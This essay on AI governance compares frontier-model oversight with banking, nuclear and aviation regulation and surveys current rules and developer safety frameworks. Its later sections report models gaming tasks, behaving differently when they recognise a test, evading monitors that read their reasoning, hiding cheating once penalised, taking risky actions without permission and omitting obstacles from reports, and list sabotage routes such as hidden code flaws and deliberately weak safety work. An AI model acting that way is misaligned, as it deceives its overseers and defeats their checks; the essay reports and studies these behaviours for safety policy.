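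This approach sometimes fails. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot, who had hidden an illness from the airline, locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. In 1995 Nick Leeson bankrupted Barings, a British bank, by losing more than £800 million on trades in Singapore. He also ran the office that recorded the trades, so he could hide the losses. Better vetting might not have stopped him, but a rule against traders keeping their own records probably would have.

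In October 2026 Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, proposed that companies treat all frontier AI models in a similar way, as insider risks (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). He reasons that anyone capable with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control, and he doesn't assume that models are malicious.

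Nadella would "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". Each company would decide what a model may access and do, and would enforce those limits with controls outside the model. Every important action would leave a record that the model couldn't alter. No model would check its own work, and an authorised person could stop a model mid-task. Much of this is old advice. The 1972 Air Force panel whose work led to the Orange Book also wanted access controls that no program could bypass.

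Nadella repeated the argument in Sydney in November. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, writes that ability and authority are separate questions that different people answer. Being brilliant doesn't give an analyst the right to sign payments from the company treasury. But most companies that install an AI system, Neely writes, settle both questions with a single click.

This precedent suits a general-purpose model better than the airliner does, because people don't have a fixed function either. A bank can supervise a new employee without listing everything the employee might think of. But three differences weaken it:

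- Employers know roughly what to expect from people because they have long experience of them. Someone who has been honest for 20 years will probably be honest next week. A model may change with its next update.
- A person fears losing a licence or going to prison. The law can punish the company that made or used a model, but not the model.
- Companies can run thousands of copies of a model. Two clerks can often catch each other's mistakes, but two copies of the same model may miss the same false invoices, so the second check adds almost nothing.

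Nadella's rule against models checking their own work addresses the last of these, provided the second model doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. His approach doesn't help against a criminal who runs a downloaded model at home, because the danger is the person in charge of the model. Microsoft also sells software for managing identities and permissions, so he has a commercial reason to favor putting the safeguards in that software. His advice is still sensible for companies, which can follow it without waiting for anyone to prove a model safe.

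### Examiners inside the company

Supervision can also apply to the developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's. When Amodei proposed such teams in September, he cited banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions.

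Banks are a good precedent for regulating a company whose condition outsiders can't judge from its products. A bank can look healthy until the week it fails, so examiners read its internal records to look for trouble earlier. They also watch how managers run the business, which regulators couldn't learn about an AI developer by testing its finished model.

But by law, an American bank can't send its examiners away, and their agency can order it to stop unsafe practices or replace its managers. Gyges (2026) had already attacked the comparison in September in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't take away, and is too close to the people it examines. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them.

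METR's first major assessment under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows why authority matters. The evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, which it said was to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the removed evidence.

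Bank examiners keep their findings even more secret than METR does, so redaction alone doesn't make the comparison unfair. But their secrecy matters less because they can act on what they find. METR can only inform the public, which it does much less effectively when readers can't see the evidence.

Even examiners with legal authority may not use it in time. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not pushed the bank hard enough to fix the problems they had found.

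### What comparisons across industries found

Several researchers have compared whole industries rather than arguing from one example. *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, written by Özcan for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, examines nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. In all four, government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable, developers must show that their products are safe enough, and outside inspectors check them repeatedly. Özcan found that AI developers mostly govern themselves, and that both the danger signs they use and their planned responses are loosely defined.

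The comparison helps show what AI rules lack, especially a level of acceptable risk set by governments rather than manufacturers. It can't show that AI should have the same rules, because governments already regulate all four industries strictly. A study that included operating systems or the early internet would have found a different pattern.

Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* (2025) draws on a more varied group, with case studies of eight fields written by outside experts. Civil aviation, medical devices, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals rely on strict testing before use, which gives strong assurance but is slow to adapt. In cybersecurity and bank stress testing, where conditions change constantly, people often use tests more to learn about risks than to trigger penalties.

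Microsoft found no perfect analogy, but thought genome editing and nanoscience offered lessons for general-purpose technologies. A laboratory can use the same gene-editing tool to treat sickle cell disease or to change the colour of a tomato, and regulators can judge the danger much better once they know the intended use. This supports regulating particular uses, which also suits Microsoft because it sells general-purpose models.

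In some areas of biology, however, rules for uses are not enough, so governments also restrict dangerous pathogens themselves. If a model could give an amateur the skills of an expert virologist, restrictions on pathogens would be the closer comparison.

The experts also agreed that early decisions about testing are hard to undo. One of them, the cybersecurity lawyer Stewart Baker, said a testing system carries the "DNA" of the moment when people designed it. This is a reason to be careful about making any AI rules permanent, whether they are lax or strict.

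*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) calls civilian nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI, because in both cases the harm could exceed any company's ability to compensate the victims. American law requires reactor owners to carry insurance and limits their liability to a fixed pool of money, now about $16 billion. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima disaster would cost 21.5 trillion yen (roughly $190 billion). Taxpayers would probably have to cover most of a gap that large, which gives them a reason to demand evidence of safety beforehand.

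Kierans and colleagues side with researchers who match each kind of harm to the field that handles it best, such as cybersecurity for attacks and healthcare for decisions that doctors make with a model's help. They don't conclude that AI should simply copy the nuclear industry. Matching harms to fields is a better use of precedents than choosing one technology as the model for everything, and it fits the feature table, in which no technology matches AI on every row.

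Bhardwaj draws a different lesson from reactors. He argues that AI companies should regulate themselves as nuclear operators did, because one company's disaster would damage them all. Months after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each one. The political scientist Joseph Rees studied the institute and found that it depended partly on government power to back it up. The institute had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators were sleeping on duty, and its owner then replaced its top managers.

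### From airplanes to nuclear materials

Amodei doesn't think any one analogy will stay right. He considers cars, airplanes and drugs the best comparison "at least at the current stage". He thinks the most powerful systems may come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials", perhaps relatively soon, in which case he would want harsher measures. For now, he thinks governments should write rules for the dangers already emerging and prepare to act faster later.

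The change would be substantial, because an aviation authority checks whether a product is safe enough to use, whereas nuclear inspectors check who has the material and whether any is missing. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and its inspectors check that no such amount has disappeared. Someone who steals a model copies it and leaves the original in place, so an inspector who counted models would find nothing missing. Governments could more easily count the specialised chips that developers need to train the largest models.

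Amodei's view also explains why people choose different precedents for the same technology. If we count only the harms AI has already caused, its score for worst loss falls from 2 to at most 1, while its scores for recovery and for learning from small accidents each rise from 1 to 2. Operating systems then differ from AI by one point, medicines and the internet by 3, electricity by 5, airliners by 8 and reactors by 9. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of AI to ordinary general-purpose technologies fits these scores well.

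Scoring the feared future systems instead leaves the worst loss at 2 but lowers both recovery and learning to 0. Operating systems are still the closest match overall, but they now differ from frontier AI by 6 points, and reactors and electricity tie at 10. On the four features that measure the need for approval, reactors move from last place to a tie with operating systems for first. The other three features don't change, so the future risks make approval more necessary without giving anyone better evidence for granting it.

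A government that waits for the future risks to appear may respond too late, as Congress did with steamboat boilers. But as Baker warns, officials who design a system around disasters that never come may find it very hard to dismantle.

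## What evidence is asked of AI developers now, and what have they supplied?

None of the main rules for frontier models in Europe or the United States sets a target failure rate or requires approval before release. They mostly require each developer to write down its own standard, follow it and report what it finds. Developers have supplied a good deal of evidence, mostly test results and expert judgment, and some of it goes beyond what the law requires. But models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested, which may make the test results less reliable.

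### The rules in Europe and America

The strictest of these rules is the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations carries "systemic risk". The developer must test such a model with state-of-the-art methods and "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". The Act does not specify how small the remaining risk must be.

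Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Under that chapter, a company may go ahead with a model only if its systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable". The company decides this itself, using criteria it wrote. For each risk, it must define measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and leave a safety margin for errors in its own assessment.

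The company also sends the Commission a report on the model, but can release the model without waiting for a reply. The Commission's powers apply after release. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover and make them restrict, withdraw or recall a model that poses a serious risk. These powers resemble an aviation authority's power to ground an airliner more than its power to certify one.

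California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a large developer to write, follow and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer approaches national and international standards, according to the California Legislature, but the developer decides which ones to adopt. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) notes that the developer must also post a report before making a new frontier model available. Nobody has to approve the report. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

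SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These thresholds, like those in Anthropic's later proposal for federal law, specify the size of the harm but not its probability. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own framework, so companies that commit to less in their frameworks run less risk of a fine.

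The law also leaves room to argue about what a company promised. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model the company rated as highly capable at cyberattacks. The group said OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model, and that OpenAI had left them out. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act alone for long periods, Fortune reported.

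New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", a phrase that JD Supra noted would need later regulations or lawsuits to define. The ban was dropped in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article on the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul had complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended law largely follows California's, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days.

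California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, contained a similar ban on releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk". American legislators have twice passed a test that could have stopped a release, but neither test became binding. Hochul's complaint was reasonable, because a developer can't prepare evidence for a limit that nobody has defined, but New York removed the limit instead of defining it.

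The federal government has no law of this kind. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" and specifies no response if officials find something alarming.

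The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, because the criteria are secret, and that the public won't get to comment on them. Some secrecy is sensible, since publishing a list of dangerous hacking tasks could help attackers, and developers could train their models to fail those tasks. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold is in the right place. The firm expects that the voluntary review could become hard for developers to refuse.

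On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the rest. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes part of the deal as "police yourselves". Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal duties.

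Under the accord, the outside evaluator assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the text in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). This check is useful, but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a company intended its monitoring program to flag half of all attempted cyberattacks, and an evaluator confirmed that it did, the company would pass.

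| Rule | Operative test | Failure target | Confidence | Release gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable" | Developer sets its own criteria | Safety margin; outside evaluators, with exceptions | Developer decides; Commission can order a recall |
| California's SB 53 | Developer follows its published framework | None; the law defines only the size of the harm | Developer describes its methods | None; developer must publish a report |
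| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as California's | None | Much the same as California's | None |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | Model reaches a classified level of cyber skill | None | Classified test | None; access is voluntary |
| White House Accord | Controls "are operating as intended" | None | Outside evaluator | None |

China comes closer to combining a numerical target with required approval before release, though mainly for a different purpose. Companies must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public. Under regulators' 2024 technical requirements, testers had to ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers had to be acceptable. Many of the questions concern politically forbidden content. A limit of one bad answer in ten would be useless for preventing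 catastrophe, but the rule shows that a government can require a general-purpose model to pass a fixed test before release.

### Fixed limits and moving ones

Because the laws refer to the developers' own frameworks, those frameworks contain most of the actual standards. All three leading companies use capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards when a model can do something dangerous. None of the companies states a maximum acceptable probability of a catastrophe.

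OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, sets two capability levels based on the risk of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "High" capability could help people cause such harm by existing routes, and OpenAI promises not to release one without safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model with "Critical" capability could create new routes to such harm, and OpenAI promises to halt its development until the company has worked out what safeguards would be good enough.

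The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case once a model reaches certain "critical capability levels". One of the company's internal governance bodies must find the case adequate before the model is released. This is close to the aviation procedure, except that in aviation the FAA makes that judgment, not the manufacturer.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company not to train a model unless it had adequate safeguards ready, but Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Time, it now promises to delay development if its leaders believe both that Anthropic is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The company also promised to publish regular risk reports and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. It can still pause voluntarily, as it did in November with general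 releases of new advanced models, but outsiders can no longer hold it to its original promise.

The other two companies also take competitors' actions into account. OpenAI may loosen its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must first confirm publicly that the situation has changed and find that looser safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind warns that whether it adopts some measures may depend on whether other companies do too. Under the European code, a company can skip outside evaluation for a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed.

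Comparison makes sense for a single decision. If thieves can already download a model that writes working attacks, withholding a second one with the same skill protects few people. The trouble comes when companies repeat the comparison. Suppose each company may release a model that is 10% riskier than the riskiest one on sale. After ten releases the permitted risk has risen by a factor of

1.1^10 ≈ 2.6

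although every company followed the rule.

A fixed baseline prevents this drift. For biological weapons, OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, before powerful chatbots existed, so a model released in 2026 can't pass merely because its rivals are equally dangerous. Keeping the baseline puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage once rivals ignore it, and OpenAI's exception for competitors would then apply.

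### The suspension of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic made the comparative argument in public when the US government acted against its models. The company released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent it a letter that used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic turned off both models for every customer to comply, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

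Anthropic said the government believed it had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable's safeguards. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Anthropic replied that the risk was no different from that of models already on the market. It disputed that a "narrow potential jailbreak" justified recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use.

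Even if the two sides had agreed on every technical fact, they could still have disagreed about the recall, because in June 2026 neither could point to a usable standard for when a jailbreak justifies one. AISI testers had found jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of harmful request in every system they examined up to late 2025. For biological misuse, the time experts needed to find one had risen from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. If any jailbreak were grounds for recall, no chatbot would remain on sale. A usable standard would have to specify what the jailbreak let an attacker do, how much skill and time it took to find, and whether to compare the result with other models or with a fixed limit.

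The executive order was only ten days old, and officials still had seven weeks to develop its classified test. In January 2025, Trump had also rescinded an earlier order under which the Commerce Department was to collect red-team results from developers, so the government lacked that source of evidence when it needed some quickly. *Just Security* adds that some allied governments were already relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, so the recall also created safety risks. Dean Ball, a former adviser on AI to the administration, called the decision "baffling".

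The government may have been right to act, since the details of a serious jailbreak would be dangerous to publish. But developers learned little from the episode about what evidence would satisfy officials next time, and the September accord did not set a standard for it either. Models of this class were back on the market by 9 November, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 for general use and Mythos 5.2 for approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research.

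### A risk report, from claim to evidence

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026 shortly after the model's release, is a good example of what a leading developer can offer. It covers only the risk that the model, while working inside Anthropic, another company or a government, might act against people's wishes on its own initiative and so contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that this risk was "very low but not negligible".

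The argument has three main parts:

- The model probably has no hidden, lasting goals that conflict with its instructions. Anthropic relied on its tests of the model's behaviour, on research into the model's internal workings and on the record of similar earlier models, which many people had used without finding such goals.
- The model is not good enough at deception to have fooled those tests. For example, it has trouble with complicated reasoning unless it writes the steps down, where people can read them.
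- Even a model with bad goals would struggle to do lasting damage. Anthropic considered eight ways it might try, such as slipping hidden flaws into code or secretly doing poor work on safety research, and explained what monitoring, security or human review would get in its way.

Anthropic also disclosed awkward findings. Opus 4.6 was better than its predecessor at carrying out a secret side task without alerting a monitor, and in coding work it sometimes took risky actions without permission. Under time pressure, Anthropic's engineers had used the model to fix the software used to test it, which a model with bad goals could in theory have exploited.

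This is a real safety case in outline, with a claim, an argument and evidence that other people can challenge. Its weak point is that the first two parts depend on each other. If the model can fool the tests, the tests provide little evidence about its goals. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three parts has a 10% chance of being wrong. Treating them as independent gives a 0.1% chance that all three fail, but the chance is 1% if the first two always fail together and the third is independent of them.

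METR reviewed the report in March and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It warned that the model's awareness of being tested may have made the results on its behaviour less reliable, and wanted more work on the problem. Customers had already been using the model for weeks by then, so the review came too late to affect the decision to release it, though it could improve the next report.

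Some of the other evidence for the same model was weaker. Opus 4.6 scored so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research skill that the company could no longer use them to show the model was below its next threshold. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. The employees knew the work well and their judgment is useful, but a survey of so few of the company's own staff is weak support for a claim that outsiders can't check.

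### When models recognise a test

In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9%, for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated nearly 80 times as often as Astra. The scenarios are not a random sample of what customers ask agents to do, so these figures are better for comparing models than for predicting how often any of them will cheat at work. None of the rules in the table above sets a cheating rate that would keep a model off the market.

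Astra's low score is less reassuring than it looks. OpenAI reported in the model's system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), that Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI separately announced that Astra took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. These findings don't prove that Astra recognised Gray Swan's scenarios.

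The effect on a test can be large. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of jobs when it thinks nobody is testing it, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests in ten, the measured rate is

0.1 × 10% = 1%

If its successor recognises 99 tests in 100, the measured rate falls to 0.1%. The developer would see a tenfold improvement, even though the new model cheats its customers as often as the old one did. Running more tests of the same kind would make the measured rate more precise without correcting the error.

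There is experimental evidence that models behave differently when they think they are being tested. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules secretly, and the rate at which it did so in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The training also made the model more likely to mention that it might be in a test. When the researchers changed how often the model thought it was being tested, its behaviour changed too, so part of the improvement came from awareness of testing. Apollo later declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6 because the model mentioned that it might be in a test so often that Apollo expected to learn little without substantial further experiments.

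*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor, describes the danger using a distinction familiar from oil refineries, between evident and hidden failures. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the essay in December 2025, though the opinions in it are not necessarily MIRI's. People notice an evident failure, such as a flat tyre, in normal use, but they notice a hidden one, such as a flat spare, only when they need the part. A valve meant to cut off the fuel to a furnace, for example, may be stuck for years without anyone noticing until there is a fire.

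The engineer worries that developers may turn evident failures into hidden ones. If they find a model deceiving people in a test and then train it to pass the test, they may get an honest model or one that deceives more skilfully. OpenAI researchers demonstrated a version of this in 2025, when they penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning and it learned to keep cheating without writing about it.

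Developers can partly correct for a model recognizing that it is being tested. They can test it on copies of real work, which it has more trouble telling from real use. They can also suppress the internal activity linked to test awareness. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, which gave an idea of how much the ordinary tests had missed. But these methods require access to private data or to the model's internals, so outside testers with only the public product can't use them.

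### What safety engineers find missing

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York, a centre for safety engineering, examined the growing research on safety cases for frontier AI from the standpoint of older industries. AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their success in nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification holds only if the researchers also adopt the methods that made safety cases work there, and they think the researchers have so far mostly adopted the term without the methods.

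Their main complaint is that much of the AI work on safety cases begins only when the model is finished, to judge whether it is safe to deploy. In established practice, engineers start a safety case when they start the design and keep it up to date until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues point out that an airplane is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, not because the test airplanes didn't crash. For an AI model, those earlier decisions include what to leave out of the training data and whether to adopt a design whose reasoning people can't read.

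They also found gaps in the arguments themselves. One published template goes straight from test results to the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining how the results support it. If a model fails 20 hacking exercises, someone still has to write down why those exercises represent real attacks, whether the testers tried hard enough to make the model succeed, and what will happen when users give it better tools, so that reviewers can challenge the reasoning.

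Feakins and colleagues also question what counts as a hazard. Some AI researchers analyze only disasters that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask when a model that pursues a slightly wrong goal becomes a hazard under such a definition, since the same fault could cause a nuisance in one setting and a disaster in another. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk has the same difficulty. Boeing's misjudgment of how serious an MCAS activation could be shows the danger of underrating a fault at the start.

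AI researchers have a partial defence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* quotes one of the papers it criticises, by Clymer and colleagues, as noting that the framework it proposes could also help decide whether to continue training a model. An engine designer knows early on what the engine must do, but the MIRI essay describes predicting a model's abilities before development as "borderline impossible". Developers can't write down a hazard that comes from a skill they don't know the model will have. This explains why so much of the work comes late, but they could still plan what they would do if certain skills appeared, and update the plan as training goes on.

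Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, has a different objection to safety cases. Greenblatt would prefer developers to concentrate on gathering evidence, and thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" because people who set out to argue that a system is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't. Feakins and colleagues answer that the purpose of a good safety case is to gather evidence about risk, and that Greenblatt is describing "paper safety", a well-known failure in which the document merely confirms a decision already made. Both are right about the danger, and whether a developer avoids it depends largely on whether anyone can reject the case. Under the present rules, nobody outside the company can do so before release.

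In its own example, the York team breaks down the goal that a frontier system should not lead to catastrophe into two hazards, deceptive behaviour and help with weapons, and assigns controls to each stage of the model's life. The evidence comes from published research on various models, so the example illustrates what a good case would look like but doesn't show that any particular model is safe.

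The MIRI essay calls for numerical risk estimates. Refineries and similar plants usually give managers an estimate of the risk if they do nothing, a plan for addressing it, and an estimate of the residual risk. The engineer knew of no major AI company that had published anything like a concrete estimate of residual risk. Anthropic's estimate, "very low but not negligible", could mean 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million. In the November essay on pacing AI, Amodei likewise writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but doesn't say how small.

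The engineer also tries a rough calculation. It starts from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. An international ban on superintelligence might reduce the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and a huge investment in safety research by another factor of 10. From 5%, the best case is

5% / (100 × 10) = 1 in 20,000

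That is still about 17 times Compton's limit of three in a million for the first atomic bomb. The survey figure is a poor starting point, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give, and the engineer admits that the reductions are guesses. The stronger point is that a company that tells the public its risk is acceptable should be able to say roughly how large that risk is and why it believes the estimate.

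### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies hold much of the evidence that would settle these arguments, such as training records and logs of what agents do when staff use them. In the autumn of 2026, two developers began to let outsiders see more of it.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, gives six people employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

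OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Each works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

The choice of scope may matter as much as the redactions. An evaluator with unrestricted access to the company can investigate a surprise, such as an agent that reached the internet during a test, while one limited to an agreed task may have to ask permission to look further. Delay is also a bigger problem with AI than with most products, because a developer may have replaced the model by the time readers learn what was wrong with it.

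Amodei writes that the White House Accord "advocated similar steps across the industry". The Accord does call for an independent outside evaluator at each company, but its layer on evaluators does not require companies to give them employee-like access. A company could satisfy that layer by hiring an auditor who reports only to the board. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI announced that its evaluators could stop a release.

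## What would a proportionate standard of evidence look like?

An evaluator with the power to stop a release would still need a standard for judging it. Older industries demand stronger evidence where a failure would do more harm, and most proposals for AI follow the same principle, but few set a limit on how large the risk can be. A numerical limit would be hard to apply to the gravest harms, because the chance of a mistake in the safety argument may be far larger than any risk the public would accept.

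### How older industries grade evidence

IEC 61508, the industrial safety standard, bases the reliability required of safety equipment on the danger it guards against. Suppose a chemical reactor would burst once every ten years without protection, and the tolerable rate is once every 20,000 years. The automatic shutdown system may then fail at most once in every 2,000 times the plant needs it. The standard groups these limits into four safety integrity levels, each ten times stricter than the one below. One failure in 2,000 falls within level 3, which runs from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000.

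The level also affects how engineers work. The standard highly recommends specifying software in mathematical language at level 4, but makes no recommendation about it at level 1. A colleague outside the project may assess a level 1 system, but a level 4 system needs an assessor from a separate organisation. From level 2 upwards, the standard advises against using AI to correct faults, and engineers who do so anyway should explain why. As with DO-178C's levels for aviation software, there is little hard evidence that the recommended practices deliver the intended failure rates.

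Nuclear regulators use a proportionate standard called the graded approach. The US Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities by whether an accident could have effects beyond the site, across the site, or only near the facility. A small store of radioactive samples needs a much shorter safety analysis than a large reactor, but the contractor who runs it must document the reasons for doing less. Contractors may not use grading to weaken their checks on whether a change to a facility falls outside its approved safety analysis. A similar rule for AI would allow lighter testing of a weak model, but the developer would always have to check whether an update had undermined the safety case for the old version.

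British employers must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test comes from a 1949 court case about a miner who died when part of an unsupported mine roadway collapsed. An employer may stop adding precautions only when further ones would take money, time or trouble grossly disproportionate to the risk they would remove.

Suppose a new valve would cut the yearly chance of an accident that kills 50 people from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, and would last 20 years. On average it would prevent

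50 × 0.00009 × 20 = 0.09 deaths

At £2 million per death, close to the value British officials use, the benefit is £180,000. A Health and Safety Executive official suggested to the 1980s inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear plant that spending up to ten times the benefit could be reasonable where the risk to the public was high. On that basis, the owner should buy the valve if it costs less than £1.8 million. If the owner refuses and the case goes to court, they have to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

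ALARP usually operates between two fixed limits. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 unacceptable for a member of the public, and a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). Critics call ALARP vague and say it discourages innovation.

In all these regimes, the worst harm a failure could plausibly cause determines how strong the evidence must be and how independent its reviewers must be. Anyone who wants to do less has to justify it. The developer of a small model that sorts holiday photographs could therefore rely on its own tests. A developer whose model might help someone start a pandemic would need outside reviewers and far stronger evidence, even if the two companies were the same size.

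The rule is harder to apply to a general-purpose model than to a shutdown system, because nobody can list everything people might do with the model.

### From a tolerable risk to a test

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, propose risk thresholds, which cap the acceptable likelihood of a given harm. In principle they prefer these to the capability thresholds that AI companies now use. A model can have an alarming capability that few criminals want or could use, so a limit on capabilities alone may be too strict or too lax.

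Testers can measure many AI capabilities, but nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend deciding first how much risk is tolerable, then using that to help set the capability threshold. They would use training computing power only to identify models that deserve a closer look.

Suppose a government will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a model helps someone start a deadly outbreak. If 100 people a year would seriously try, the model can give each of them at most a one-in-a-million chance of success. Testers would then look for the level of biological skill in a model that corresponds to that chance. If a new model raised the chance to 1 in 100,000, its safeguards would have to stop at least nine attempts in ten. These figures are invented, but the calculation shows that the government needs evidence from both intelligence agencies, which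 know most about the number of attackers, and developers, which know most about the model.

The scope of a threshold matters as much as the number. American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for harm from debris, toxic gas and blast. The FAA replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, close to the old total of 90. If AI regulators set separate limits for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, the public would face the combined risk. The period matters too. A twelve-month period would suit a company's yearly planning, but it could miss an attack by a terrorist, who might take longer than that to build a weapon.

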